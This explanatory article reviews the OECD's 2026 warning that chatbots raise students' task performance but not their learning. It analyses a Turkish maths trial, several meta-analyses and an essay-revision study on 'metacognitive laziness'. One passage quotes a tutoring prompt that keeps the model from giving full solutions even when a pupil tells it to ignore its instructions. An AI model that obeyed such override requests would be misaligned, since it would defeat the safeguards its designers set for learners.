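# The OECD's January 2026 warning that AI chatbots raise students' task performance but not their learning

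## What the OECD published in January 2026

The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* is a book-length review of research on generative AI in schools and universities. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other content on request, and most people use it through a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is an intergovernmental body in Paris with 38 member countries, most of them rich. It cannot set a country's school policy, but education ministries listen to it, partly because it runs PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds in science, reading and mathematics.

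The finding that made the news was that students who do their work with a chatbot often produce better work but do not necessarily learn more, and sometimes do worse than their peers when they no longer have the chatbot.

### Who wrote it

Stéphan Vincent-Lancrin, a senior education economist at the OECD, edited the book and wrote the opening overview with his colleague Quentin Vidal. Outside academics wrote seven of the other twelve chapters, and four more are interviews with specialists. After two general chapters, the book deals with students, then with teachers, and finally with the running of institutions and with research. Korea and England helped pay for the project.

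Spain's Ministry of Education wrote in *Presentación oficial del informe Digital Education Outlook 2026* (2026) that the launch was in Paris on Monday 19 January. The OECD's events page lists a virtual launch on 20 January.

The book reviews existing studies, some of them by its own contributors, and contains no new experiment on learning. Dragan Gašević of Monash University, who wrote the second chapter with Lixiang Yan of Tsinghua University, also co-authored two essay-revision studies behind the warning. Ryan Baker and colleagues use their chapter to present JeepyTA, a teaching assistant they built. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a field this young, but it means the reviewers were not always independent of the evidence.

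### How many students use chatbots

When the OECD published its report, there were no authoritative figures for comparing students' use of AI across countries, so Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal drew on separate surveys.

| Survey | Students | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, 2024 | Representative sample aged 8 to 18 | At least weekly: about 8% in primary school, 30% in lower secondary, half in general upper secondary, 40% in vocational education |
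| Estonia, 2024 | About 16,000 | For their studies: 74% in lower secondary, 90% in upper secondary |
| Seven European countries, 2024 | More than 7,000 aged 12 to 17 | 48% had used ChatGPT |
| Germany, 2025 | More than 23,000 in higher education | 94% used AI, 65% daily or weekly |

The rows measure different things. The Swiss figures count weekly users, the Estonian figures count anyone who uses AI tools for studying, and the European survey asked about a single product. The German survey covered only a few subjects, including engineering and psychology. Still, use rises steeply with age in Switzerland and Estonia, and it has risen over time where researchers have asked more than once. In France, 55% of higher education students used generative AI in 2023 and 82% in 2025. In the United States, between a quarter and a third of secondary students had used it for schoolwork in 2023, and close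 to half of middle and high school students reported some use a year later.

Results from the OECD's 2025 PISA test, released in September 2026, have since filled part of the gap. Most of the students tested now use chatbots for school tasks, according to El Mostrador's *Conclusiones PISA 2025* (2026).

How students use AI matters more to the argument than how many use it. In the seven-country survey published by the Vodafone Foundation, students described what they did with AI outside school when no teacher had told them to use it. They used it to look up information (56%), have terms and concepts explained (45%) and get complete solutions to their tasks (31%). Only 20% used it to plan their learning or track their progress. The reasons Estonian students gave most often were better scores, easier tasks and saved time. Schools usually choose the technology their pupils learn with, but students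 already have AI at home for free, so even schools that have never bought an AI product face the question of how it affects learning.

### Good work and learning are different things

The OECD's warning depends on the distinction between task performance and learning. Task performance is the quality of a student's work when help, such as AI, is available. Learning is a lasting gain in knowledge or skill, which shows when the student works without that help.

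In an invented example, a pupil named Ana has ten equations to solve for homework. Alone, she would get six right. She pastes the hard ones into a chatbot, copies out the steps and hands in nine correct answers. Her classmate Ben works alone, gets six right and spends half an hour struggling with the other four. Three weeks later, they sit an exam on ten similar equations without their phones. Ben gets seven right and Ana gets five. Ana's homework mark reflected her task performance, but a teacher who used it to judge learning would have wrongly ranked her above Ben.

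The OECD also separates general-purpose chatbots from educational AI tools. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are meant for any use, and a student who asks one for the answer will normally get it. Developers build or configure educational AI tools for teaching, for example to give hints instead of the answer. Both kinds can run on the same underlying model.

The line between educational tools and general-purpose chatbots is blurry in practice. The OECD's examples of educational tools include both Khanmigo, a tutor from the non-profit Khan Academy that teaches by asking questions, and Gauth, an app that solves homework problems from a photograph. Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal suspect that some tools marketed as educational don't merit the label. A general-purpose chatbot can also help students learn when a teacher guides its use. In a Nigerian trial that the OECD cites,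 students who worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot, under their teachers' instructions learned more than students who had no access to it.

### How researchers measure the difference

Comparing Ana with Ben cannot show whether the chatbot hurt Ana's exam result. She may have understood less algebra to begin with, or slept badly before the exam. Surveys have the same problem, because students who rely on chatbots may differ in ability or motivation from those who do not.

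A randomised controlled trial avoids this problem by assigning pupils at random. Researchers might toss a coin for each of 400 pupils to decide whether the pupil practises with a chatbot or a textbook. With that many pupils, the two groups will be much alike in everything else, including things nobody measured. If their exam results then differ by more than chance would explain, the researchers can attribute the difference to the chatbot. With twenty pupils they usually can't, because a few strong students in one group could create a gap or hide one. A study that small has low statistical power, meaning it has little chance of detecting a real effect.

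To compare results from different tests, researchers convert them into effect sizes. The usual unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. If exam marks average 60 with a standard deviation of 15, a group that averages 63 is ahead by an effect size of 0.2 (3 divided by 15). If the marks follow a bell curve, a gain of that size moves a pupil from the middle of the class to above about 58% of it. By the convention the OECD uses, an effect below 0.2 is small and one between 0.2 and 0.6 is medium. Turkish students who had practised with a general-purpose chatbot scored 17% below the comparison group's average mark in their exam. That figure, the best known in the book, is a percentage of that average rather than an effect size.

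### The claim and its limits

On its web page for the book, the OECD writes that general-purpose tools can improve students' performance on tasks but "do not necessarily lead to learning gains". This leaves open whether chatbots harm learning on average, and how often they do. A few sound studies in which students produced better work but did no better on exams are enough to support the OECD's statement, and such studies exist.

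The OECD adds that in several of these studies, students who had used a chatbot lost their advantage in exams without it, and sometimes did worse than the other students. It attributes this to cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to an outside aid. It is particularly worried about metacognition, the planning, monitoring and checking of one's own thinking. Researchers who watched students revise essays coined the term "metacognitive laziness" for letting an AI tool do that part of the work. The OECD presents this as a risk to long-term skills, but does not claim to have measured long-term effects.

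The OECD is less careful elsewhere. The summary at the top of the same web page omits "necessarily" and states that handing tasks to generative AI without pedagogical guidance brings "no real learning gains". In a blog post that month, the OECD wrote that students in several studies gave better answers with a general-purpose tool but that their exam performance "got worse". Of the studies in the overview chapter, only the Turkish trial has that result. The slides of Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education, are closer to the evidence. They state that using such tools does not automatically lead to learning and "sometimes even deters understanding".

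Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal are open about the weaknesses of the research, though a reader has to collect the caveats from different parts of the chapter:

- Most results come from very short interventions, and few researchers have followed students who use the tools continuously.
- Apart from the Turkish trial, with its 1,000 or so students, the studies behind the warning have less statistical power.
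- The favourable studies of educational AI tools are few, and they often lack power too.
- Most research so far has dealt with general-purpose tools, so knowledge of what makes an educational one effective is "just emerging".

Gašević and Yan add that researchers in the field have themselves confused learning with performance. They also report that nobody had yet published an evaluation of Khanmigo's effect on learning.

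The evidence is also limited because several of the main trials used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and had replaced well before the OECD published its warning. A newer model makes fewer mistakes, which should help students who want an explanation but also makes copying more tempting. It is unclear from these trials which effect is larger.

These limits weaken the OECD's good news more than its warning. The OECD says on its web page that educational tools "designed or used with an intentional pedagogical purpose", unlike general-purpose chatbots, tend to show "sustained" improvements in learning. That is a strong claim for this literature. The overview's clearest success, a physics trial at Harvard, lasted two weeks, and in Türkiye the students who practised with a tutoring version of the chatbot did about as well in the exam as those who had studied alone. A few examples are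 enough to show that students can produce good work without learning, but showing that a class of products reliably produces lasting learning takes many trials and long follow-up, which the OECD did not have.

### What the OECD asks of governments

The OECD begins its recommendations by saying that education should aim first at knowledge and skills that students can use without generative AI, then bring in educational AI tools, and only after that general-purpose chatbots. It does not propose a ban. Students have chatbots at home whatever the school decides, and Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal expect many of them to need such tools at work.

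Governments should also encourage the development of educational tools that teachers and students help design and researchers test. Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal want an evaluation of whether a tool improves learning, or teachers' skill, as a minimum condition for adopting it. This condition is more demanding than it looks, because on Gašević and Yan's account Khanmigo could not yet have met it. The more familiar recommendations are to set clear rules on privacy, safety, bias testing and suitability for a child's age, and to provide devices, internet connections and training so that poorer schools do not fall behind.

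Some governments had already started programmes to bring chatbots into schools. Estonia's AI Leap programme, which started in the 2025–26 school year, is to give upper secondary students free access to chatbots configured for learning. Greece is piloting ChatGPT Edu in selected upper secondary schools and monitoring the effects on teaching.

The OECD mainly advises teachers to design the task before bringing in AI, and to stay responsible for whatever the AI produces. Teachers who keep AI out of their lessons may still have to change their assignments. The OECD's example is a programming course that Kosar and colleagues redesigned. They rewrote the homework so that a chatbot could not complete it directly, had students defend their code aloud in the lab, and moved the mid-term exam to pen and paper with an emphasis on concepts. Students with and without access to generative AI then had similar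 learning outcomes. This was one course, but a school could make the same changes without buying anything.

### How the warning spread

Many readers learned of the OECD's warning from a short story by the German news agency dpa. The Indian newspaper The Sunday Guardian ran it unaltered on 20 January as *Better results, less learning* (2026). The American site GovTech used the headline "Students Produce Better Work With AI, but Learn Less".

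Much of the dpa story in The Sunday Guardian is accurate. The writer kept the hedge, reporting that chatbots "don't necessarily lead to learning progress". The story also reported that the advantage disappears in exams, contrasted chatbots with educational tools and included the advice to use AI selectively. But it left out the caveats about short interventions and small samples, and named none of the book's experiments. It referred to children and pupils throughout, although only the Turkish trial in the overview's case against general-purpose chatbots involved schoolchildren, and the other studies there tested university students.

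Two smaller changes by dpa altered the meaning. The OECD credited tools that were "designed or used" with a teaching purpose, but dpa credited only tools developed for education, which leaves out teachers who make good use of an ordinary chatbot. The OECD also wrote that AI could help inexperienced tutors, which dpa changed to inexperienced teachers.

The opening sentence of the dpa story says AI leads to "laziness and disinterest". The OECD's phrase, "metacognitive laziness and disengagement", appears further down as a quotation, without an explanation. A student can work hard all evening and still be metacognitively lazy, by accepting every correction a chatbot offers without ever asking what was wrong with the draft. Calling this "laziness" makes a problem with how students use a tool sound like a fault of character. It also suggests the wrong remedy, since telling such a student to try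 harder would not help.

Other outlets framed the report differently. Education Today's *GenAI Does Not Automatically Lead to Learning* (2026) followed the OECD's web page closely, but the editors added a line about "intellectual laziness" above the text. In Italy, Tremolada called the Turkish result cognitive doping in *Ai goes into the classroom and makes maths grades soar*. By 9 March, the Malaysian newspaper The Star was running the dpa story with a headline that described chatbots as making students "inefficient", which the OECD had not claimed.

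### A harsher verdict from the United States

The OECD did not try to weigh the benefits of AI in education against its harms, but the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, did so in the same month. In *A new direction for students in an AI world*, Brookings' Center for Universal Education concluded that the risks of generative AI in children's education currently "overshadow its benefits". The researchers consulted more than 500 students, teachers, parents, education leaders and technologists across 50 countries and reviewed over 400 studies. They also ran a Delphi panel, in which experts give their judgements in rounds and revise them after seeing what the others said.

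Brookings examined a wider range of effects than the OECD, covering children's emotional development, trust in teachers and safety as well as learning. Rebecca Winthrop, a co-author of the report, argued in an NPR story carried by GBH that children who practise their social skills on agreeable chatbots will struggle with people who disagree with them. The two organisations propose similar remedies. Brookings also wants tools that "teach, not tell", designed with help from teachers and students.

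The Brookings study's overall verdict is harder to check than anything in the OECD's overview because it depends on how much weight each harm and benefit gets. Penuel (2026), in *NEPC Review*, praised the study's breadth but objected that it does not weigh its evidence systematically and leaves unclear who should carry out its twelve recommendations.

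## The Turkish mathematics trial

The experiment behind the 17% figure took place at one large high school in Türkiye in the autumn of 2023. Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Alp Sungu of the University of Pennsylvania led it, and Özge Kabakcı, a former head of the school's mathematics department, led the writing of the lesson materials. The team released the results in July 2024 as a working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the journal version on 1 July 2025 with the same headline figures and a narrower title, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. The narrower title is fair, since only one of the two chatbots in the trial did measurable harm. The journal appears to have issued no correction or retraction.

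### How the trial worked

Nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11 took part, in about fifty classes. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics curriculum. (The OECD's overview chapter gives the number of sessions as six.)

Each session began with the teacher reviewing a topic the class had already studied, such as combinations or the equations of lines. Pupils then worked through practice problems, the only part that differed between the groups. One group had its course notes and textbook. The second also had laptops with "GPT Base", a chat window much like ChatGPT, and the third had laptops with "GPT Tutor", which looked the same but had instructions to protect learning. Everyone then put the books and laptops away and sat a four-problem exam.

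For each exam problem, the teachers had written a practice problem on the same idea. In one grade 11 session, pupils practised finding the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. In the exam they had to find the line through (1, −2) perpendicular to −x + 2y = 4. A pupil who had understood the first problem had a good chance of solving the second.

The researchers assigned whole classes to the three conditions. This amounts to random assignment of pupils, because the school places pupils in classes at random, except in its honours classes, which the main analysis leaves out. That analysis covers 839 pupils: 320 with notes and textbook, 242 with GPT Base and 277 with GPT Tutor. The three groups had nearly identical previous grades. In five class sessions pupils did not get their chatbot, once because the laptops came late, but leaving those sessions out barely changed the results.

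Graduate students from two Turkish universities marked the papers, so teachers could not favour their own pupils. Practice and exam marks both counted towards course grades, which gave pupils a reason to take the exam seriously. It also meant that pupils earned marks for correct answers they copied from the chatbot, as with ordinary graded homework.

### What the researchers told each chatbot

Both versions ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and differed only in the prompt, the hidden instructions that the model receives before a pupil types anything. For GPT Base, the researchers gave the model the problem and asked it to tutor the pupil through it and to "follow the student's instructions carefully". A pupil who asked for an answer usually got one.

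The GPT Tutor prompt was much longer. It instructed the model to ask what the pupil had done so far and where they were stuck, and to wait for a reply before helping. The model was then to start with as little information as possible and add more only if the pupil still struggled. It was never to give the full solution, even if the pupil told it to ignore its instructions. If a pupil reached a correct answer unaided, the model was to confirm it and ask for an explanation.

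Teachers supplied the other half of the prompt. For every practice problem, they wrote at least one correct solution, listed mistakes that pupils were likely to make and explained how to respond to them. For the parallel-line problem, they gave the answer (2x − 3y + 13 = 0) and the steps to reach it, and warned that some pupils would take the slope of the original line to be 2 instead of 2/3.

GPT Tutor therefore differed from GPT Base in two ways. It gave hints instead of answers, and it had access to the correct solution. Comparing the two groups' scores cannot show which difference mattered more.

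### The results in marks

The table converts the results to marks out of 100. Each chatbot group's figure is the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect of that group's chatbot.

| Group | Practice, with any chatbot available | Exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 13.7 marks, or 48% of the textbook group's average of 28.4, and GPT Tutor raised them by 36.1 marks, or 127%. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 5.4 marks lower than the textbook group, or 17% of the textbook group's average of 32.1.

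The percentages look large partly because the problems were hard, some of them from university entrance exams, and no group had a high average. The 17% drop was a fall in the average mark from 32 to 27. Each exam had four problems, so pupils lost about a fifth of one problem on average. The drop is about 0.2 standard deviations, on the OECD's border between a small and a medium effect, which is still a lot for a single practice period to cause.

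The 17% drop is also an imprecise estimate, with a margin of error that runs from about 1 mark to about 10. The main analysis adjusts for pupils' previous grades, their teacher and the person who marked their paper, among other things. A simpler comparison of group averages, which the researchers registered before the trial, gives a drop of 3.5 marks, or about 11%. Other versions give drops of 4 to 7 marks. The GPT Base group did worse in all of these analyses, so the direction of the result is much more certain than its size.

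The GPT Tutor result has had less attention, though it illustrates the OECD's point at least as well. Pupils who used the tutor scored more than twice as high as the textbook group in practice, so a teacher who saw only that work would have thought the tutor a great success. But the same pupils did no better in the exam, and the margin of error rules out a gain of more than about 2 marks.

Both chatbots also narrowed the gap between strong and weak pupils during practice, but in the exam the gap was as wide as in the textbook group.

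### What pupils did with the chatbots

The researchers kept every message and sorted pupils' opening messages by type. With GPT Base, between half and two-thirds of opening messages in each session were either the pasted question or a request for the answer. Requests for help solving the problem never passed 15%. Pupils with GPT Tutor also pasted in questions at first, but by the fourth session their most common opening was an attempted answer for the chatbot to check (24%), followed by a request for help (22%). They also sent more messages per problem and spent about two minutes longer in the chat.

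The researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and only 51% of its answers were correct. It used a faulty method in 42% of its answers and made arithmetic errors in 8%.

Bastani and colleagues found no clear sign that pupils did badly in the exam because the chatbot had taught them wrong methods. Faulty methods had lowered practice scores, so the researchers checked whether pupils also did worse on exam problems when GPT-4 tended to fail the matching practice problem. Arithmetic slips and faulty reasoning lowered practice scores by similar amounts. This suggests that pupils copied without reading, because the researchers expected pupils who read the solutions to catch arithmetic slips more easily. The researchers concluded that pupils had used GPT Base as a "crutch". Accepting answers unchecked also fits what other researchers call metacognitive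 laziness.

The evidence of copying is good, but the evidence that the chatbot's errors did no lasting harm is weaker. Taken at face value, the published estimates link about 2 of the 5.4 lost marks to the chatbot's mistakes and the rest to something else, presumably copying. The data are too noisy to distinguish either part from zero with confidence, so mistakes could account for a third of the loss or none of it.

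Pupils did not notice any of this. In a short survey after each exam, those who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less or performed worse than the textbook group. Those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam, although they had not. Both groups were willing to give up more exam time for a chatbot than the textbook group was, roughly two minutes more for GPT Base users and nearly four for GPT Tutor users. If pupils cannot tell when a tool is failing to teach them, schools can learn little about its effect on learning by asking them whether it helps.

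### The OECD's two versions of the result

The OECD describes the trial twice, and the first description is misleading. It appears in the editorial at the front of the book, signed by OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann. One sentence reports gains of 48% with the standard interface and 127% with the tutoring version, then adds that "students performed 17% worse once access was removed". It doesn't specify which students, so a reader can easily conclude that both chatbots lowered exam scores. The sentence ends by saying that generative AI can undermine learning unless designed to support it. This suggests that the tutoring version did not lower scores, but only a reader who already knew the result would recognise this.

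The OECD's overview chapter gets this right. Its text and chart both apply the 17% drop to GPT Base alone and put the GPT Tutor group level with pupils who studied on their own. The abstract of the journal version, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), is equally clear.

Other writers have also failed to distinguish between the two groups that used AI. FutureEd, an education think tank at Georgetown University, summed up the trial as showing that high school students who studied mathematics with AI learned less than those who practised without it, which is true of only one of the groups. The distinction matters for policy because the GPT Tutor result is the trial's main evidence that the way a chatbot is set up can prevent the harm.

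### How far the result carries

The study is strong evidence that a chatbot can raise practice scores and lower exam scores, because it was large, randomised and took place in real lessons that counted towards grades. "I wasn't expecting AI to harm student learning," Sungu told Eric Dolan for *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (2026).

The trial is much weaker as evidence about students in general. All the pupils attended one atypical school, where three-quarters had two parents with university degrees and more than 60% had private tutoring. The subject was mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong and easy to copy, and writing may work differently. Chatbots were less than a year old when the sessions began, and pupils may since have developed better or worse habits in using them.

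A more serious limit is that pupils sat each exam straight after practising, within the same 90-minute session. The OECD is worried about lasting knowledge and skill, but the trial measured what pupils could do minutes later. With four sessions over one semester, it can't show whether the gap closed by the end of the year as the textbook group forgot what it had gained, or widened as GPT Base users fell further behind.

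Newer models rarely get a school mathematics problem wrong, but they remove none of these limits. If the chatbot's mistakes caused part of the exam loss, that part should shrink, but practice scores would rise too. On problems that GPT-4 always solved correctly, the estimated practice gain from GPT Base was about 36 marks, as large as the gain from GPT Tutor. With today's models, a plain chatbot would probably make homework look even better, while a pupil who only copies would learn no more than before. Teachers would have less need to write out solutions for a tutor like GPT Tutor, but someone would still have to tell it not to give them to pupils.

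*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of university studies, found no significant difference in outcomes between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It suggests this is because the tasks rarely required more than GPT-3.5 could do. Both models are well behind what students use now.

The trial also doesn't show how much a better tutor could help. Sungu described GPT Tutor to Dolan as "fairly simple prompt engineering", and its failure to raise exam scores is a poor guide to later designs such as the Harvard physics tutor. Even early chatbots could produce useful teaching material. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a mathematics experiment with 274 participants, in which people who received hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, against about 2% for people who had no help. "No help" is an easier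 standard to beat than a textbook and notes, but the result suggests that the problem in Türkiye was more how pupils obtained answers than the use of AI-written explanations.

### The meta-analyses that found large gains

In 2025, the literature included meta-analyses that seemed to far outweigh the Turkish trial. In a meta-analysis, researchers pool the results of many experiments into one average, which they usually report as Hedges' g, measured in standard deviations.

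The most widely shared meta-analysis, by Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University, pooled 51 studies and reported in May 2025 that ChatGPT improved learning performance by g = 0.867, a very large effect for any change in teaching. Other researchers cited the paper more than 500 times, and education technology companies used it to promote their products, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026).

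Two researchers at the Arctic University of Norway, Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic, found the analysis unsound. The paper's chart of the pooled studies implied an effect closer to 0.5 than to 0.867. Wang and Fan had also included a retracted study and mislabelled several others. The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026. The editor writes in the notice, reproduced in *Retraction Note* (De Martin, 2026), that the problems undermine confidence in the analysis and its conclusions. Wang and Fan did not respond to the journal's correspondence.

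Other favourable meta-analyses still stand. Deng and colleagues pooled 69 experiments from 2022 to 2024 and reported better academic performance, higher motivation and reduced mental effort, according to *Does ChatGPT enhance student learning?*, a page from the University of Maine at Presque Isle. It is odd to count reduced mental effort as a benefit, since the OECD's concern is that students skip the effort that learning takes. *A Meta-Analysis of ChatGPT’s Influence on Learning Achievement* (Doo and Park, 2026) pooled 22 publications and found an average effect of 0.573, with a higher effect of 0.928 among middle and high school students.

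The main problem with such averages is that they can include measures of task performance, such as grades for an essay or program that students produced with ChatGPT open. Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in education*, used Deng's meta-analysis as their example and objected that many outcome measures had no clear link to durable learning. The Turkish trial shows how much the choice of measure matters. If Bastani's team had stopped after the practice problems, they would have reported gains of about 0.5 standard deviations for GPT Base and 1.3 for GPT Tutor, and both would have counted as successes in a meta-analysis. On the exam, the effects were −0.2 for GPT Base and roughly zero for GPT Tutor.

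Weidlich and colleagues also criticised the comparison groups. If a class that gets ChatGPT along with new group projects and extra feedback does better than a class that gets its usual lectures, the projects or feedback may be the reason. Alyssa Lawson and colleagues checked the studies included in the meta-analyses by Deng and by Wang and Fan, and found that most had not properly matched the teaching in the two groups. Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, describes their work in *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, published on Code Acts in Education.

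Publication bias adds to the problem, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish positive results than null ones, so an average of published studies tends to be too high. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, František Bartoš and colleagues examined 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses and found strong evidence of severe publication bias. Results also varied so much between studies that a single average describes few real classrooms. Bartoš and colleagues think it plausible that AI helps learning, but in a passage quoted by Code Acts in Education, they conclude that the evidence does not yet justify concrete recommendations for teaching or policy.

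That criticism also weakens confident claims of harm. The Turkish trial is better evidence than most of the studies in these averages, but it is only one trial, and a good experiment at another school could find the opposite.

Some newer meta-analyses are more careful, and their estimates are lower. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026) is a "living" meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics, updated as new experiments appear. Its second version covered 21 studies and found an average effect of 0.42, with a plausible range from 0.13 to 0.72. A separate check found weak evidence against publication bias, but the range extended down to zero after allowing for such bias. In programming, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) treats productivity and learning separately, as the OECD's distinction requires. The average effect on learning stayed between 0.06 and 0.21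 when the researchers left out each study in turn.

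## Essay revision studies and "metacognitive laziness"

The Turkish pupils who did worse in the exam had mostly asked their chatbot for answers. The OECD says a chatbot can also hold back students who use it as a teacher might wish, to get advice on a draft they have already written. Its explanation is that these students can still let the chatbot do the thinking that would have taught them something. Much of the evidence comes from a laboratory experiment in which university students revised an essay.

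### How offloading could reduce learning

Leila, an invented student, has an hour to improve an essay. She has to notice that her third paragraph does not answer the question (diagnosis), decide whether to cut or rework it (planning), rewrite it (correction) and compare the new version with the marking criteria (evaluation). Diagnosis, planning and evaluation are metacognition, because she is examining and directing her own thinking. A chatbot can do all four steps in response to one request to improve the essay. Leila still decides whether to accept the new text, but she can do so without understanding what was wrong with the old one.

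Leila misses the practice of recalling ideas or working them out, which generally helps people remember them better than only reading them. Mistakes are also useful. If she tries and fails to join two paragraphs, she learns that she does not know how the ideas connect, which a ready-made transition would have hidden. Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, add that difficulty prompts people to think more carefully, so a student who finds the work easy may not think to check it. They expect that avoiding the effort can become a habit.

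Offloading is often harmless. If Leila's course is about building an argument, she loses little by using a spelling checker, and it leaves her more attention for the argument. She also loses little by handing over a step she has already mastered. Offloading becomes a problem when the tool takes over the skill she is trying to learn. A good tutor may also do the hard step for her at first, but will hand it back as she improves, which teachers call scaffolding. A general-purpose chatbot will normally keep doing it for as long as she asks.

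### The essay experiment

Fan and colleagues recruited 117 university students in the summer of 2023, all of whom spoke English as a second language. The students had two hours to read material on AI, scaffolding and differentiated teaching (adapting lessons to different pupils), and to write an essay of 200 to 400 words on education in 2035. They then had an hour to revise it. The researchers had assigned them at random to four groups of 25 to 35, which differed only in the help available during that last hour:

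- One group had no extra help.
- One group could chat with GPT-4, which already had the reading material, the marking criteria and the student's draft. The researchers had set it up to give advice and not to write the essay.
- One group could chat live with a human expert, an editor and researcher who taught academic writing.
- One group had "checklist tools", which gave feedback on grammar, academic style, originality and content when a student pressed a button. Some of these tools also ran on GPT models, so this group was using AI too.

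The students took a ten-question test on AI in education before and after the task. Afterwards they also took a transfer test, a measure of whether they could apply what they knew to a new area, AI in healthcare.

| Group | Essay before revision (out of 25) | Essay after revision | Gain on knowledge test (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra help | 14.7 | 16.3 | 20 |
| ChatGPT | 13.5 | 17.1 | 19 |
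| Human expert | 14.9 | 16.4 | 14 |
| Checklist tools | 14.4 | 15.8 | 16 |

(The published table repeats the checklist group's first essay score where its final score should be. The 15.8 here is the first score plus the reported improvement.)

The ChatGPT group improved its essays by 3.6 points, more than twice as much as any other group, and this is the result people usually quote. But the group also started with the lowest scores, and its final essays were only 0.8 points better than those of students who had no help, a gap that could easily arise by chance in groups this small. Comparing improvements is reasonable because the starting differences were also within the range of chance, but the chatbot's advantage looks much smaller in the finished essays.

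None of the differences on the knowledge test was statistically significant, and on the transfer test all four groups averaged between 77% and 79%.

Motivation did not differ significantly either, although some researchers expect offloading to reduce it. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) gives the reasoning: people enjoy a task more when they feel in control of it, and a student who hands over the planning gives up some of that control. The paper cites the essay experiment in support, but the students with ChatGPT reported slightly more interest in the task than those who worked alone.

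### How the researchers measured metacognition

The idea of metacognitive laziness comes from the computer logs. The software recorded page views, clicks, mouse movements and keystrokes, which Fan and colleagues translated into actions and then into mental processes. Opening the marking criteria and scrolling through them counted as "orientation", or working out what the task required. Creating a plan in the planning tool counted as planning, and looking at the timer counted as monitoring. Leaving the essay to check the instructions and then returning to it counted as evaluating.

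By these counts, students with ChatGPT were not lazy when revising. They planned and monitored their work about as often as students working alone, and they consulted the instructions and marking criteria more. They spent less time on the reading material, but so did students who had help from a human expert.

The evidence for metacognitive laziness is mainly the order in which students did things. Fan and colleagues calculated how likely students were to move from one process to another. Students working alone moved more often between their essay and the reading material or instructions. Those with ChatGPT tended to circle between the chatbot, their essay and evaluation. Students with the human expert moved more often between the marking criteria and evaluation, which the researchers took as a sign that a human teacher prompts more metacognition. However, students with ChatGPT were more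 likely to go from planning to reading than those working alone or with the expert, which is some evidence against laziness.

These patterns are good evidence that students organised the hour around the chatbot. They are weaker evidence about how hard the students thought, because the software put every exchange with ChatGPT into a category called "other". It recorded a student who asked which marking criteria her essay failed, and then thought carefully about the reply, the same way as one who asked for a better sentence and pasted it in. The software also automatically counted opening the checklist after working on the essay as evaluation. The checklist group recorded the most evaluation, but some of its lead came from this rule.

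### What students asked the chatbot

Chen and colleagues (2025) examined those exchanges by coding screen recordings with a model of help-seeking that the psychologist Sharon Nelson-Le Gall published in 1981. In this model, a person notices that they need help, decides to ask, chooses whom to ask, makes the request and then judges whether the answer helped. Researchers in this tradition also distinguish instrumental help, which lets you finish the job yourself, from executive help, where someone else does it for you.

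Fan's (2024) webinar slides, *Learning and Regulating with ChatGPT*, summarised the findings while Chen's paper was still a draft. Students often did not follow the steps in order. They asked the chatbot practical questions to improve their essays, and the researchers were concerned that students who got executive help from it did little monitoring or evaluation and tended to skip the last step, judging the answer.

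A kinder explanation for some of this behaviour is that, according to Fan, students found it socially easier to ask ChatGPT than to ask the expert. One student who had worked with the expert hoped that a teacher would "never get tired and judgmental" about questions. A student may ask a chatbot many small questions because nobody will think less of her, and some of those questions may be worth asking. *Asking generative artificial intelligence the right questions improves writing performance* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) also compared what students asked a chatbot and a human tutor and, as its title indicates, linked some kinds of question to better writing.

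The slides also show that Chen's study and the one on metacognitive laziness come from the same experiment, so they are not two independent results.

### Was it laziness?

Fan and colleagues describe their findings more cautiously than their title suggests. They write that ChatGPT may "potentially trigger" metacognitive laziness, and they list the lack of an established measure of it among the study's limitations.

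The lack of a learning gain is weak evidence that ChatGPT harmed learning. Students who used it gained almost exactly as much knowledge as those who worked alone, so the test detected no loss. The test was also poorly suited to detecting an effect, because the chatbot helped with writing, while the test covered facts about AI that students had two hours to read about before anyone had a chatbot. Nobody asked the students to write or revise another essay without help, which would have shown whether they had become better or worse writers.

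The groups, with about 30 students each, were also too small to reliably detect a difference of less than roughly 0.7 standard deviations. The exam loss in the Turkish trial was about 0.2 standard deviations, and this experiment would probably have missed a loss or gain of that size.

Fan and colleagues argue that students transfer knowledge better when they regulate their own learning, and they cite as support the finding that the ChatGPT group did no better on transfer than the other groups. But the students who had no help, and so had to regulate everything themselves, did no better either. If the theory explained this result, those students should have scored higher on transfer than the other groups.

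It is also possible that the students were being efficient. They had one hour, a set of marking criteria and a chatbot that already had both the criteria and their draft, so consulting it repeatedly was a sensible way to raise their score. The researchers saw some students paste in the chatbot's example sentences, which is closer to what most people would call laziness, but they did not report how many did so or whether those students learned less.

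The experiment therefore supports the OECD's narrower point that students can produce better work without learning more. It does not show that students thought less, or that thinking less harmed them.

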